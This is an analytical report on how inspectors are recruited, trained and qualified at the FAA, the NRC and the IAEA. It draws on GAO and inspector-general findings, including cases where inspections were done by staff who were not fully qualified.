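The Department of Transportation objected that GAO should have counted answers of "moderate extent" as positive. The objection was reasonable, since an inspector with a moderate amount of technical knowledge may do the job well. The survey also measured inspectors' confidence, and GAO didn't test what they knew. Nor could GAO compare inspectors' training with the inspections they carried out, because it couldn't sort the FAA's activity records electronically in the way it needed. But the FAA couldn't show that its inspectors knew enough, because it hadn't finished working out what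 each specialty required.

GAO also found that the aviation industry delivered nearly half of the FAA's technical training in the 2004 fiscal year. The FAA paid for most industry training, but from 2002 through 2004 it received about 17 percent in exchange for a service, such as authorizing the company's own staff to carry out inspections. One regional official identified 57 occasions in five years when inspectors had accepted free training from aircraft manufacturers or operators. Manufacturers are often best placed to explain their own aircraft, so a ban would have deprived the FAA of expertise. GAO instead recommended safeguards to ensure that accepting training didn't limit the agency's power to enforce its rules.

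Inspector training cost the FAA an average of $43 million a year from 2002 through 2004, or about $11,600 for each of its 3,700 inspectors. The agency knew little about what the training achieved. Its 2002 training order required staff to evaluate whether trainees liked a course and learned from it, but only encouraged staff to check whether it changed how trainees worked.

In 2020 GAO also found that the FAA did not regularly check whether its courses, taken together, taught inspectors in each specialty what their job required. The FAA reviewed courses individually, using evaluations by students, instructors and supervisors, and since 2018 Flight Standards had reviewed each course every year before teaching it. Flight Standards was reviewing its curriculum for new recruits but had no plans to repeat that review or extend it to the specialty courses.

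GAO based this finding on training policies and interviews with officials, industry associations and unions. It interviewed field inspectors in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, and those interviews didn't represent the whole country. The finding therefore shows that the FAA lacked a check on its training, but it doesn't show that inspectors lacked particular skills.

In one of GAO's cases, though, inspectors did lack a skill. They couldn't properly certify farms and other agricultural operators that used drones, because their course hadn't explained how the rules applied. The training division updated the course after programme managers complained. FAA officials told GAO that they generally waited for a new regulation to become final before deciding whether it needed new training, since a draft might change. That avoids wasted work, but inspectors may have to enforce a rule before there is a course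 on it.

Flight Standards also had no inventory of its inspectors' skills because, an official explained, inspectors were hired with the skills they needed. In 2005 FAA officials had given a similar reason for not offering more technical training. Hiring experienced people does shorten their initial training, but their experience goes out of date, and an agency that relies on it needs some way to notice. The FAA accepted GAO's recommendations to assess both skills and curricula regularly.

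### Hiring faster than the Academy could train

In the 1980s the FAA tried to expand its inspection force quickly. Deregulation had brought many new airlines and aircraft, yet the agency had cut its number of inspectors, and until 1985 it had no method for deciding how many it needed, as GAO reported in 1987. The FAA then set out to grow from 1,926 inspectors at the end of fiscal year 1987 to 3,048 by the end of 1991, a 58 percent increase.

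In 1988 the FAA took about 90 days after receiving an application to put a qualified applicant on its register of candidates. The time from a region's request for candidates to the chosen person's scheduled first day averaged 53 days in fiscal year 1986 and 94 in fiscal year 1987. Hiring could take longer than these two stages combined, because an applicant could wait on the register for up to a year between them.

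Training was the tighter limit. The Academy taught new inspectors in classes of 8 or 16, depending on specialty, and trained about 300 a year. The FAA's target for the end of 1988 was 2,088 inspectors, which left 960 to add over the next three years, or 320 a year. Its regions had lost 135 inspectors in the 1987 fiscal year. If losses had continued at that rate, the agency would have needed to hire about 455 people a year, about 50% more than the Academy could train.

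The FAA chose not to expand the Academy. One official told GAO that it would be unwise to add instructors for a few years and then cut them once the agency reached its staffing goal. Instructors were also hard to find, because a field inspector who moved to the Academy often had to accept a lower grade and give up career progress. Higher pay might have eased the shortage, but each new instructor would still have meant one fewer experienced inspector in the field.

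Because budgets arrived late, the FAA made 52 percent of its 1987 inspector hires in the last quarter of the fiscal year, and 30 percent in the last month. This made training delays worse, because the recruits needed the same courses at the same time. The number of inspectors waiting for initial training fell from 213 in October 1986 to 74 by June 1988, but GAO expected the backlog to persist as hiring continued. Many recruits spent several months in a regional office before their first course.

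By 1988 inspectors already in the job were missing training too. Airworthiness inspectors, who check maintenance and avionics, received only half the training that the FAA had planned for them that year, according to GAO's *Aviation Training* (1989). The agency was short of qualified instructors and courses. GAO also found that 495 of the 786 operations inspectors whose duties included checking pilots in flight, or 63 percent, hadn't received the flight training that the FAA required every six months. The agency often waived the requirement and let them carry on.

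GAO proposed reducing the demand for training. The FAA had given flight-check duties to most of its operations inspectors, including some who made only a few checks a year. GAO recommended that the FAA work out how many inspectors the checks needed and train only those. It later marked the recommendation as implemented because the FAA had staffed a headquarters office to oversee regional training, although that was not quite what GAO had recommended.

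More money didn't produce a quick recovery. In *Staffing, Training, and Funding Issues for FAA's Major Work Forces* (1990), GAO calculated that the agency would still be about 500 inspectors short after completing that year's hiring. *Serious Shortcomings in FAA's Training Program Must Be Remedied* (1990) reported that by June the FAA had made little progress on a six-year, $406 million plan to modernise training for all its main workforces, mainly because funding was limited and the plan needed revision. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) still reported that some inspectors had worked without appropriate or current credentials.

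The FAA's experience suggests that an agency planning to grow this fast should recruit instructors at least a year before the main intake. This is difficult politically as much as practically, because instructors don't add to the number of inspections in their first year, and Congress was judging the FAA by how many inspectors it had.

### Losing more inspectors than it hires

In the 2025 fiscal year, the FAA hired 338 aviation safety inspectors and lost 424, a net loss of 86. It plans to hire 351 in the 2026 fiscal year and forecasts average losses of 292 a year over the next decade. The agency would gain 59 inspectors in 2026 if losses match that average, but would lose another 73 if they stay at the 2025 level.

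Retirement will probably remain a large source of staff losses. The average age of the aviation safety staff is 54, and those in safety-critical jobs who retired over the past two fiscal years did so at 66 on average. Few leave as soon as they become eligible, so retirements should come steadily rather than all at once. But the people who retire are often those who have been there longest and could teach the most.

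A fall in staff numbers understates how much working time an office loses when trainees replace qualified inspectors. Suppose, as an invented example, that an office has ten qualified inspectors and one trainee, and that each trainee takes up a fifth of one colleague's time. The office has 9.8 inspectors' worth of time for its own work. If two qualified inspectors leave and the FAA sends one recruit, the staff falls from 11 to 10, or 9 percent. But the eight remaining qualified inspectors must now train two people, which leaves 7.6 inspectors' worth of time, a fall of 22 percent.

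The loss shrinks when the trainees qualify, but the shortage can delay that because busy inspectors have less time to take trainees along and watch them work. Replacements also need the same specialty as the inspectors who left. A departing avionics inspector may have been the only person in the office qualified to train others on a particular task, and a newly hired pilot can't take over that role.

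The FAA could borrow trainers from other offices or ask retired inspectors to return part-time. It can also give recruits credit for levels 1 and 2, which suits a workforce hired in middle age. Online courses already make up more than a quarter of the introductory hours in Flight Standards, so the Academy's classrooms limit training less than they did in 1988. But recruits must still demonstrate every task to a qualified trainer.

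## Safeguards inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA teaches its recruits together in one class that starts on a fixed date, so much of a new safeguards inspector's wait comes before the first day of work. Unlike the NRC and the FAA, the agency also needs the consent of the state it wants to inspect for each inspector it wants to send.

### What the inspectors check

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states that join it without nuclear weapons to conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. According to Nikitin's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, these agreements cover all nuclear material of potential proliferation concern in a state's peaceful activities. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration.

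*The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011), a lecture by a member of the agency's training section, describes safeguards as an audit system. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA. They count and identify items, and measure some of them independently. They most want to rule out the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a nuclear bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

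The IAEA aims to detect a loss of nuclear material within a month if the material has not been irradiated in a reactor and a state could use it directly in a weapon. The goal is three months for the same kind of material once irradiated, and a year for material that would need further processing, such as low-enriched uranium. These goals largely determine how often inspectors visit.

Audits of this kind can miss whatever a state leaves out of its declaration. Before 1991 Iraq had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha site, but it was also secretly working there on uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and weapons design. An inspector who checked only the declared buildings could have found everything in order. In 1997, after the discovery of this work and later events in North Korea, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors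 more information and access to more places.

Recruits have to learn to audit declared material and to notice signs of undeclared work. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### From the vacancy notice to the first day

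The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) is a vacancy notice for the grade at which many inspectors start. Applicants need a degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. They need at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, and must be able to write good analytical reports in English. Experience inside nuclear facilities is desirable but not required.

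The agency now accepts a wider range of degrees. In 2001 it asked for a degree in nuclear science, chemistry, physics, engineering or electronics, or possibly accounting, and for six years of experience at this grade, according to its magazine, the IAEA Bulletin (2001). It has since added information analysis and international relations, which suit an inspectorate that now spends more of its time judging whether everything known about a state is consistent.

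Recruits who know nuclear technology well may still have a lot to learn about safeguards. The class described in the IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) included a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, a former employee of British Nuclear Fuels and an Indonesian safety engineer with 20 years of experience. The engineer had never come across some of the legal and technical matters the course covered.

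The IAEA can fill several inspector posts from one vacancy notice, as it did for its 2025 intake, and everyone selected starts training together.

| Step | Date | Months since the notice appeared |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA posts the notice | April 23, 2025 | 0 |
| Applications close | June 11, 2025 | Under 2 |
| Introductory training starts | March 2026 | About 10 |
| Introductory training ends | August 2026 | About 16 |
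| Contract ends, if it began with the training | Early 2029 | About 46 |

Because the course has a fixed start date, selecting recruits faster doesn't necessarily get inspectors into the field sooner. Candidates chosen by September 2025 would still have had to wait until March for the course. The agency may also put suitable applicants on a roster for later vacancies, which could save a round of recruitment but not the wait for a class. Recruits must be available for all six months, so someone who can't leave another job in time probably has to wait for the next intake.

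The cohort system makes good use of scarce instructors and training sites. A course that depends on borrowed nuclear facilities would be hard to run separately for each recruit.

### The Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards

All new inspectors take the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards. It lasted ten weeks in 2001 and three months in 2010. It now lasts six months and has ten modules. Eleven inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven began it in March 2025.

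Part of the increase may come from a change in what the agency counts as part of the course. In 2001 recruits took a separate reactor exercise after the ten-week course, whereas the three-month course of 2010 included an exercise at an operating power plant at the end. But an exercise at one plant is unlikely to explain why the course has doubled in length since 2010.

The most likely reason is that inspectors have more to learn before their first visit. In 2001 the agency taught the skills for finding undeclared activities in separate courses, starting with a week-long seminar and moving on to subjects such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery. Most states with safeguards agreements now also have an additional protocol, so a recruit could need these skills almost at once.

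The course first has to bring recruits with different backgrounds to a common level. It covers the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and the agency's legal powers. Recruits then learn to audit records, measure nuclear material, and use seals and cameras. In 2010, recruits took written and oral tests. Therese Renis, an experienced inspector who taught part of the course, said that it couldn't teach recruits everything but could equip them to start work in the field.

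### Practising with real material and at real plants

Inspectors need to measure nuclear material without damaging it, which is called nondestructive assay. They usually do this by detecting the gamma rays or neutrons the material gives off. Since 1980 the IAEA has required all new inspectors to take a two-week course in nondestructive assay at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States within their first year (Summerscales 2026, *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*). Los Alamos developed many of the instruments, and the instructors either developed the equipment or are experts in using it.

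Trainees there measure real plutonium and uranium in several forms. In one exercise, an instructor from Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the class a closed container, and they use a radiation detector to find out whether it holds plutonium. Trainees can start at 8:30 a.m. without hours of security checks, which is unusual for a place with such material. The drawback is that a compulsory part of an international inspector's training depends on one member state's laboratory.

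Seals show inspectors whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. With the traditional type, an inspector runs a wire around the item and closes the wire's ends inside a metal cap with unique markings. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to headquarters for examination. The IAEA is gradually replacing this type with one that inspectors can check on the spot, by comparing new photographs with three that they took when they fitted it. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) reports that inspectors use more than 100 types of equipment, so experienced inspectors also have to keep learning.

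Cameras record what happens between visits, and inspectors service them and review the images. In some inspections, they also count spent fuel in a storage pond. Two inspectors stand on a bridge over the water. One identifies the fuel assemblies through a camera that picks up their faint glow, and the other helps check the count against the plant's records.

Recruits combine these techniques in a comprehensive inspection exercise. In the 2001 version, they went to a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, and practised checking its whole inventory of nuclear material. They audited the records, verified fresh and spent fuel, and documented everything as they would in a normal inspection. The agency held three of these exercises in the year to June 2025.

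The Additional Protocol calls for different skills. It gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice in some cases. The state may restrict what they see to protect sensitive information. In 2001 the agency had a course on preparing for these visits, carrying them out and reporting on them.

A companion course taught inspectors to notice and remember buildings or equipment that didn't fit a state's declaration, and to draw conclusions from them. Another covered environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a small cotton cloth to pick up dust. Laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material in that dust. Inspectors learned to plan where to take samples and practised collecting and handling them in real or simulated conditions.

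The IAEA still relies on its member states for much of this practice. It ran 78 training courses for safeguards staff in the year to June 2025, counting repeats, and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities. Supporting states provided many of the sites and instructors. Even with more money, the agency couldn't expand its practical training without more help from those states.

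### First inspections and working alone

In 2001, recruits who had finished the introductory course and the reactor exercise went into the field with more experienced inspectors. This practice seems to have continued. According to the IAEA's notice for the 2023 intake, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, new inspectors work closely with a colleague one grade above them.

Inspection teams usually have two to ten members, depending on the facility, although the IAEA has also described one or two inspectors as typical for a normal inspection. A day in the field starts with security checks and a meeting with the operator and state representatives. The team reviews the accounts, then spends four to six hours inside the facility, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. In the evening, a coordinating inspector collects the other inspectors' summaries and assigns each of them part of the report.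 A recruit can therefore contribute to an inspection long before being ready to lead one.

The IAEA doesn't publish how long it takes before a recruit may inspect alone or coordinate a team. It expects inspectors to take up their full duties after the six-month course, but those duties don't necessarily include inspecting alone. It also expects them to become responsible for a facility or site, or to coordinate the evaluation of a state, "after appropriate training and mentoring", but it sets no date for this.

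A cautious planner would allow one to two years after the course. In 2001, inspectors had roughly that long to complete their next compulsory courses, which covered further measurement techniques and more complicated facilities. An inspector who had not taken them would have been a poor choice to lead a visit to a fuel fabrication plant, where material is loose and harder to account for than complete fuel assemblies. The same inspector might have been able to lead a visit to a simple reactor much sooner.

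Inspectors get their field practice in short periods. They travel for around 100 days a year, so one who finishes the course in August can expect about 33 days of travel before the end of December, including time in transit. They spend the rest of their time in the office, reviewing data, preparing for visits and helping to evaluate states.

### Getting a state to accept an inspector

Before a trained inspector can visit a facility, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, must approve the person as an inspector. The state must then consent to the person's designation.

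The standard rules for designating inspectors are in INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. States adopted its wording almost unchanged, as East Germany did in its agreement, printed in English in the country's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972). The IAEA's Director General writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the person, and if it does, the Director General may designate them. The IAEA's early rules on inspectors already included the 30-day period.

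When a safeguards agreement enters into force, the agency has to check the state's initial declaration quickly. The model agreement, as quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), provides for the first designations of inspectors to be complete within 30 days if possible. Otherwise, the agency designates inspectors temporarily.

INFCIRC/540, the Model Additional Protocol, simplifies the procedure. The Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an inspector, who then counts as designated unless the state objects within three months. States must also issue visas within a month of a request. These visas must allow repeated entry and last at least a year, so inspectors don't need a new one for every short-notice visit.

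| | INFCIRC/153 | INFCIRC/540 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency sends | A proposal for a named official | Notice that the Board has approved a named official |
| Time for the state to respond | 30 days | Three months |
| If the state doesn't respond | No designation | The inspector counts as designated |
| Whether the state can refuse | Yes | Yes |

The protocol's deadline is longer, but it prevents a state from blocking an inspector by staying silent. If the agency starts the procedure early enough, the three months can fit inside the six-month course, so designation need not delay a recruit's first inspection.

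Each state decides separately whether to accept an inspector, so the agency needs one acceptance per recruit per state. If, to use invented numbers, it wanted each of 11 recruits to be able to work in 15 states, it would need 165 acceptances. A refusal by one state affects the recruit's work only there. An international AI inspectorate would face the same step if states insisted on a say over who came, but a national one would not.

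A state can also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later. Under INFCIRC/153 the IAEA must then propose someone else, and if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the matter goes to the Board. A single refusal breaks no rule, and the model agreement does not limit a state's reasons for refusing.

In September 2023 Iran used this right to withdraw the designations of several inspectors with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision as disproportionate but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and there were already no American or British ones.

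Two months later Grossi was still calling the loss a "very serious blow" (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals (IAEA, 2025).

The agency could look for enrichment specialists among the inspectors it assigns to other states, if Iran would accept them. Training new ones would take far longer. A recruit on the 2025 timetable finishes the introductory course about 16 months after the vacancy notice, and in 2001 the compulsory follow-up courses took another year or two. Even then, the recruit would lack the knowledge of Iran's plants that the barred inspectors had built up. An agency that expects states to refuse some inspectors therefore needs more specialists than its inspections require, with a mix of nationalities.

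Designation doesn't guarantee access either. According to the IAEA (2026), its inspectors returned to Iran's Bushehr power plant at the end of August 2025, and the agency had offered to discuss with Iran how they might get access to the facilities affected by the military strikes that June.

### How the inspectorate grew

Zahradnik gives the figures for 1957, 1969, 1979 and 2008, and the others come from the agency's magazine.

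| Date | Safeguards staff | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 8 | Not given |
| 1969 | 56 | Not given |
| 1979 | 282 | Not given |
| End of 2000 | Just over 600 | 213 |
| End of 2008 | 564 professionals | 246 |
| 2010 | Not given | 250 |
| 2021–22 | About 870 | 275 to 280 |

The staff grew by about 17.5 percent a year in each of the first two periods, doubling roughly every four and a half years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and its requirement for safeguards agreements helps explain why growth continued through the decade.

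The agency created a dedicated training section only in 1980, when it already had a safeguards staff of about 280. Los Alamos had started measurement courses for inspectors in 1973, but the agency didn't give a permanent team the job of designing a full curriculum until 23 years after its founding. It could probably wait that long because it hired people with years of nuclear experience and added only a few dozen in most years.

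The later figures aren't strictly comparable, because the total for 2008 counts only professional staff, while those for 2000 and 2022 appear to include everyone. The number of inspectors also depends on the definition. In 2008 the agency had 246 approved inspectors in the divisions that mainly do inspections, and it could call on another 108 professionals from its support divisions to help with them. In 2000 about half of the 600 staff were approved as inspectors, but the agency counted only 213 designated inspectors.

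On the narrower count, the number of inspectors rose by about 30 percent between 2000 and 2021. Over roughly the same period, the number of facilities and other locations under safeguards rose by over 40 percent, from about 900 to more than 1,300. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

Technology has taken over some of the extra work. Unattended instruments can send data to Vienna, which saves inspectors the trip to collect it. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised deep-learning software to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and it reported that the software greatly reduced the time inspectors spent on reviews. These tools save qualified inspectors time, but recruits also have to learn how to use them and when to doubt their results.

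### Three-year contracts and the need for new recruits

The 2025 notice offered a fixed-term contract of 36 months. If the contract starts with the introductory course, that course takes up the first six months. The compulsory course at Los Alamos and any accompanied inspections take up part of the remaining 30. An inspector who left at the end of the first contract would have spent perhaps half of it learning the job.

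The agency can't be losing most of its inspectors after only three years. If its 275 inspectors each stayed that long, it would need about 92 recruits a year, and recent classes have had 11. At 11 recruits a year, the number of inspectors would hold steady only if they stayed for 25 years on average.

According to Los Alamos records, the laboratory trained more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors in the 50 years to 2023, or just over 20 a year. If the inspectorate averaged about 250 people, the average inspector would have stayed around 12 years. This estimate is crude because the inspectorate was smaller in the early decades and some people may have attended twice. Still, it suggests that the agency renews many contracts and that a class of 11 is well below the long-run average. If classes stay that small, the number of inspectors will probably fall unless people stay much longer than they used to.

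Fixed terms nevertheless create a steady demand for training, because the agency has to plan for some people leaving when their contracts end. They also make it easier to bring in people from more states. In 2001 the inspectors came from 69 countries, and the agency considered this diversity essential to its credibility.

Inspectors who stay need further training too. The agency rotates them between divisions to broaden their experience and keep them impartial. An inspector who moves must learn about a new set of states and facilities, and those states must accept the inspector if they haven't already. In the year to June 2025 the agency ran 47 different courses for its safeguards staff, on subjects including the analysis of information about states.

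### What the traineeship adds

Few people in states with little nuclear industry will have the five years of experience the IAEA asks for. Since 1983 the agency has run a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, aimed particularly at such states. The IAEA's web page *Safeguards training* gives the length as ten months, but the 2024 traineeship lasted nine months, and the next, which starts in February 2027, will last about eight, according to the IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026).

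Governments nominate the candidates, who need a science or engineering degree and preferably two years of related work or postgraduate study. The trainees study nuclear physics, radiation protection, reactor operation and the fuel cycle, then get an introduction to safeguards practice. They spend most of their time in Vienna and some at nuclear facilities elsewhere. The IAEA pays a stipend of about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that.

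The programme trained 191 people from 75 states between 1983 and mid-2025, an average of between four and five a year. The eight trainees in 2024 came from countries including Namibia, Togo and the Philippines. The agency plans to offer up to nine places for 2027.

The programme doesn't promise trainees a job. They can compete for IAEA posts like anyone else, but most will not yet qualify as inspectors. Someone who starts with two years of experience and adds eight months of training is still more than two years short of the five years that the 2025 notice required. Many therefore return to their national nuclear authority, which is one of the programme's aims, and may apply to the IAEA later. The agency doesn't report how many have become inspectors.

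In 2024 the agency also started TechTrack, a programme for which it is seeking funds for up to 20 junior professional posts. People in these posts would gain experience inside the agency, but it would still be years before they could fill an inspector's post.

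## Inspections done by staff who were not fully qualified

Because specialists take years to train, a manager who is short of them may send an inspector qualified in something else. The NRC's Region II office, which covers the southeastern United States, did this for about nine years when inspecting spent nuclear fuel. In 2018, a whistleblower reported that FAA inspectors who lacked the agency's required training were testing pilots.

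### Spent fuel storage in the NRC's Region II

US nuclear plants keep used fuel in pools of water, but the pools are filling up and the country has no permanent disposal site. Plants therefore move some of the fuel into dry casks, sealed containers that stand on a concrete pad. Workers load the fuel into a canister, weld the lid, dry the inside, put the canister in an outer container and move it to the pad, where it may stay for 20 to 60 years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Safety* reported in 2011 that the industry expected every commercial plant to have a dry storage site by 2025.

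Resident inspectors qualify on reactors, but spent fuel storage comes under a different part of the regulations. A storage inspector has to know how the plant's licence and the cask's certificate relate, and which changes the plant may make without asking the NRC first. The NRC therefore requires a separate qualification for storage inspections.

Region II had 16 plants with storage sites and only one inspector qualified to inspect storage, according to *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Region II's Inspections* (2023), by the NRC's inspector general. That inspector covered each plant's first loading of casks. From 2012 through 2020, resident inspectors covered the later loadings, and all of those interviewed said they had no storage qualification. Some had felt uneasy about their first few storage inspections, and two said they felt proficient after doing a few.

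In 2019 the NRC set up a team from all four regions to improve storage inspections, which brought the practice to light. One member complained that Region II was acting without authority, and members of Congress had concerns too. Senior officials in Region II knew that their approach didn't match the agency's policy, though they thought it met the policy's intent. Several officials at headquarters said they hadn't known that the resident inspectors were unqualified.

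The shortage of qualified inspectors doesn't fully explain what happened, because NRC managers could already grant interim qualification, which lets someone work alone in a specified area before finishing the whole programme. In 2013 Region II drafted a letter for granting this status to residents on the basis of their experience and earlier training, but never finished or used it. Five senior officials had the authority to fix the problem over those years, and none of those still at the agency could explain why the region hadn't done the paperwork.

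### Whether the missing training mattered

The NRC's inspection procedure estimated 100 hours for each repeat loading. Region II's residents recorded an average of about 17 hours per loading in 2018 (231 hours for 14 loadings) and 23 in 2019 (273 hours for 12 loadings). The NRC treats such estimates as planning averages and doesn't use them to judge a region, but the hours recorded were less than a quarter of the estimate. One Region II employee told investigators that the inspections "were purely a walkdown of the pad". Another was the only resident at the plant at the time and also had reactor inspections to do.

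In January 2021 the region switched to qualified inspectors, most of them borrowed. Four from headquarters and one from Region I did most of the 16 repeat loading inspections over the next two years. The qualified inspectors found six violations and at least 12 minor violations or observations, and an NRC employee said most of the violations dated from before 2021. One plant, for example, had left the maximum height for lifting a cask out of its procedures.

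None of the six violations was serious. Four were Green and two were Severity Level IV, the lowest of four levels on the NRC's other scale for violations. The inspector general found no immediate safety concern. But plants in the region loaded 123 casks in 2018 and 2019 alone, and the inspector general concluded that a significant number of the casks loaded since 2012 still hadn't had a proper inspection.

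The six violations show that Region II's inspections had missed problems, but they don't separate the effect of training from the effect of time. The inspectors who found them had more training, but they also had more time, because the region had begun to follow the whole procedure. A fully trained inspector with 17 hours might have overlooked the missing lifting limit, which a resident with 100 hours might have noticed. It is also hard to say whether six is a lot, because the inspector general gave no count of the violations that residents found before 2021 or that inspectors found in other regions.

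### A shorter route for people who already know reactors

The team whose member had complained also proposed a new "partial qualification" for fully qualified reactor inspectors who will only inspect routine loading or monitoring (Pearson 2020, *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspection Program Enhancement Initiative Assessment and Recommendations*). It covers what they are least likely to know already, such as welding, heavy lifting, and how to dry a canister.

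The NRC accepted the proposal in March 2020 and put it into effect in January 2021. The table shows what the current version, the NRC's *Training Requirements and Qualification Journal for Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspector*, requires of an inspector already qualified in reactor operations or engineering.

| | Partial qualification | Full storage qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | Cranes, welding, nondestructive testing, storage inspection | The same four, plus health physics and concrete |
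| Self-study units | 7 | 10 |
| Inspections accompanying a qualified inspector | 1 | 4 |
| What the inspector may then do alone | Inspect the operation of a storage site, including loading | All storage inspections |

The NRC (2020) later added nondestructive testing to its original list of courses for this route. It expects trainees to complete the full storage programme within 24 months but gives no timeframe for partial qualification. The four courses, seven units and one accompanied inspection required for partial qualification should take much less time, although an inspector may have to wait for a course or for a plant to load casks.

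Some NRC staff thought the agency could cut both training and inspection hours further, because the available studies found that cask loading posed very little risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted resident inspectors to do the routine inspections. Members of Congress objected to fewer hours in two letters. The team reduced the standard time for a loading inspection from 120 hours to 96, plus up to ten hours of office work if needed, and changed the interval between inspections from two or three years to three. It let each region decide whether to use resident inspectors, as long as they were at least partially qualified.

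The NRC requires a fully qualified inspector to supervise outside experts on storage inspections too, and a trainee's supervisor must be on site during a loading inspection. Region II could not provide that supervision from its own staff without taking its one specialist away from other work. It needed so many borrowed inspectors because nobody in the region began storage training until 2022, a year after the shorter route opened.

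### Pilot testing at the FAA

Inspectors from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Groups sit on Flight Standardization Boards for new aircraft types and test some of the first pilots to fly each type. These pilots include FAA inspectors and airlines' senior training pilots, who go on to test others.

In July 2018 an inspector in the Long Beach group told a manager that two of the three members of the board for the Gulfstream GVII, a business jet, hadn't completed the required training. According to documents released by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), the manager decided the next day that the board's chair could continue, citing earlier experience and on-the-job training from 2010. Later that month a union representative raised the problem, and the division that oversaw the groups halted the Gulfstream work while it reviewed training records. It closed the review in October, satisfied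 with everyone's on-the-job training except that of new recruits.

The whistleblower then went to the department's inspector general, who passed the complaint to the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation. The office reported in February 2019 that 16 of the 22 operations inspectors in the Long Beach and Seattle groups hadn't taken the formal course required for testing pilots. At least 11 of the 16 couldn't enrol because the course was open only to certified flight instructors. The FAA had hired them as airline specialists, who don't need that certificate. The office also found that the groups' on-the-job training didn't cover everything in a type-rating test.

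One of the two Gulfstream inspectors had given type ratings to 18 people, including the whistleblower, who then gave ratings to eight more. The auditors warned that each unqualified tester might create further unqualified pilots and testers. They recommended that the FAA immediately stop assigning type-rating work to inspectors who hadn't completed both the course and the on-the-job training. They also confirmed that the manager had retaliated against the whistleblower, for example by taking them off two aircraft boards and refusing telework requests.

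The FAA accepted the recommendation and stopped the boards' work, but two months later it concluded that the inspectors had been qualified. The inspector handbook allowed inspectors to qualify for a task through either a course or on-the-job training. The FAA branch responsible for pilot testing said it had meant to require both but acknowledged that the text didn't say so. The course was also on the training list for general aviation inspectors but not on the one for airline inspectors, so a manager checking the airline list would not have found it. The FAA's temporary 2019 notice on practical tests, described earlier, requires both a course and on-the-job training.

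The FAA and the auditors also disagreed about which on-the-job training counted. The FAA accepted training in how to run a Flight Standardization Board, which includes testing board members. The auditors looked for training in issuing type ratings and found that neither Gulfstream inspector had completed it when the work began.

The FAA's defence included a list of 30 entries, with names removed, showing when inspectors had passed each level of on-the-job training for running a board. Twenty-one had dates for all three levels. Their median time from passing level 1 to passing level 3 was about eight months, with a range of two weeks to 32 months. Eight inspectors hadn't finished, including two who had passed level 1 in spring 2015 and were still working towards level 3 four years later. These figures cover one specialised task and leave out the time before level 1, but they are the best evidence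 in these cases of how much the pace of on-the-job training varies. Boards meet only when a manufacturer has an aircraft to evaluate, which probably explains much of the variation.

Nobody showed that the missing course had made flying less safe. On the day the auditors reported, another FAA division waived the course requirement for the groups until September 2019. In its risk analysis, the division wrote that airline specialists had been doing this work for some time with no noticed increase in accidents or incidents. This is weak evidence, because accidents are rare, a badly tested pilot may still fly well, and the division gave no figures. But the auditors didn't retest any of the pilots either, so their warning about the consequences was also a guess. The FAA could have learned more by having a fully trained inspector retest the 26 or so pilots whose ratings were in doubt.

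### Whether 737 MAX evaluators were among them

Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the FAA on April 2, 2019, after 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Several whistleblowers had told the committee that many FAA employees, including people in the evaluation group for the MAX, lacked proper training and valid certifications. Wicker said that some of these employees might have sat on the aircraft's Flight Standardization Board. The committee was investigating whether the lack of training and certification had led to a poor evaluation of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and whether the board's report should have mentioned MCAS.

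The FAA replied two days later that every inspector who took part in the MAX board's certification work had been fully qualified. In May it added that the Long Beach complaint was only about pilot testing for a different aircraft. It said nobody in that case had alleged that inspectors weren't qualified to review technical documents or judge differences between aircraft. In June the department's general counsel repeated that the audit didn't implicate the inspectors who had worked on the MAX.

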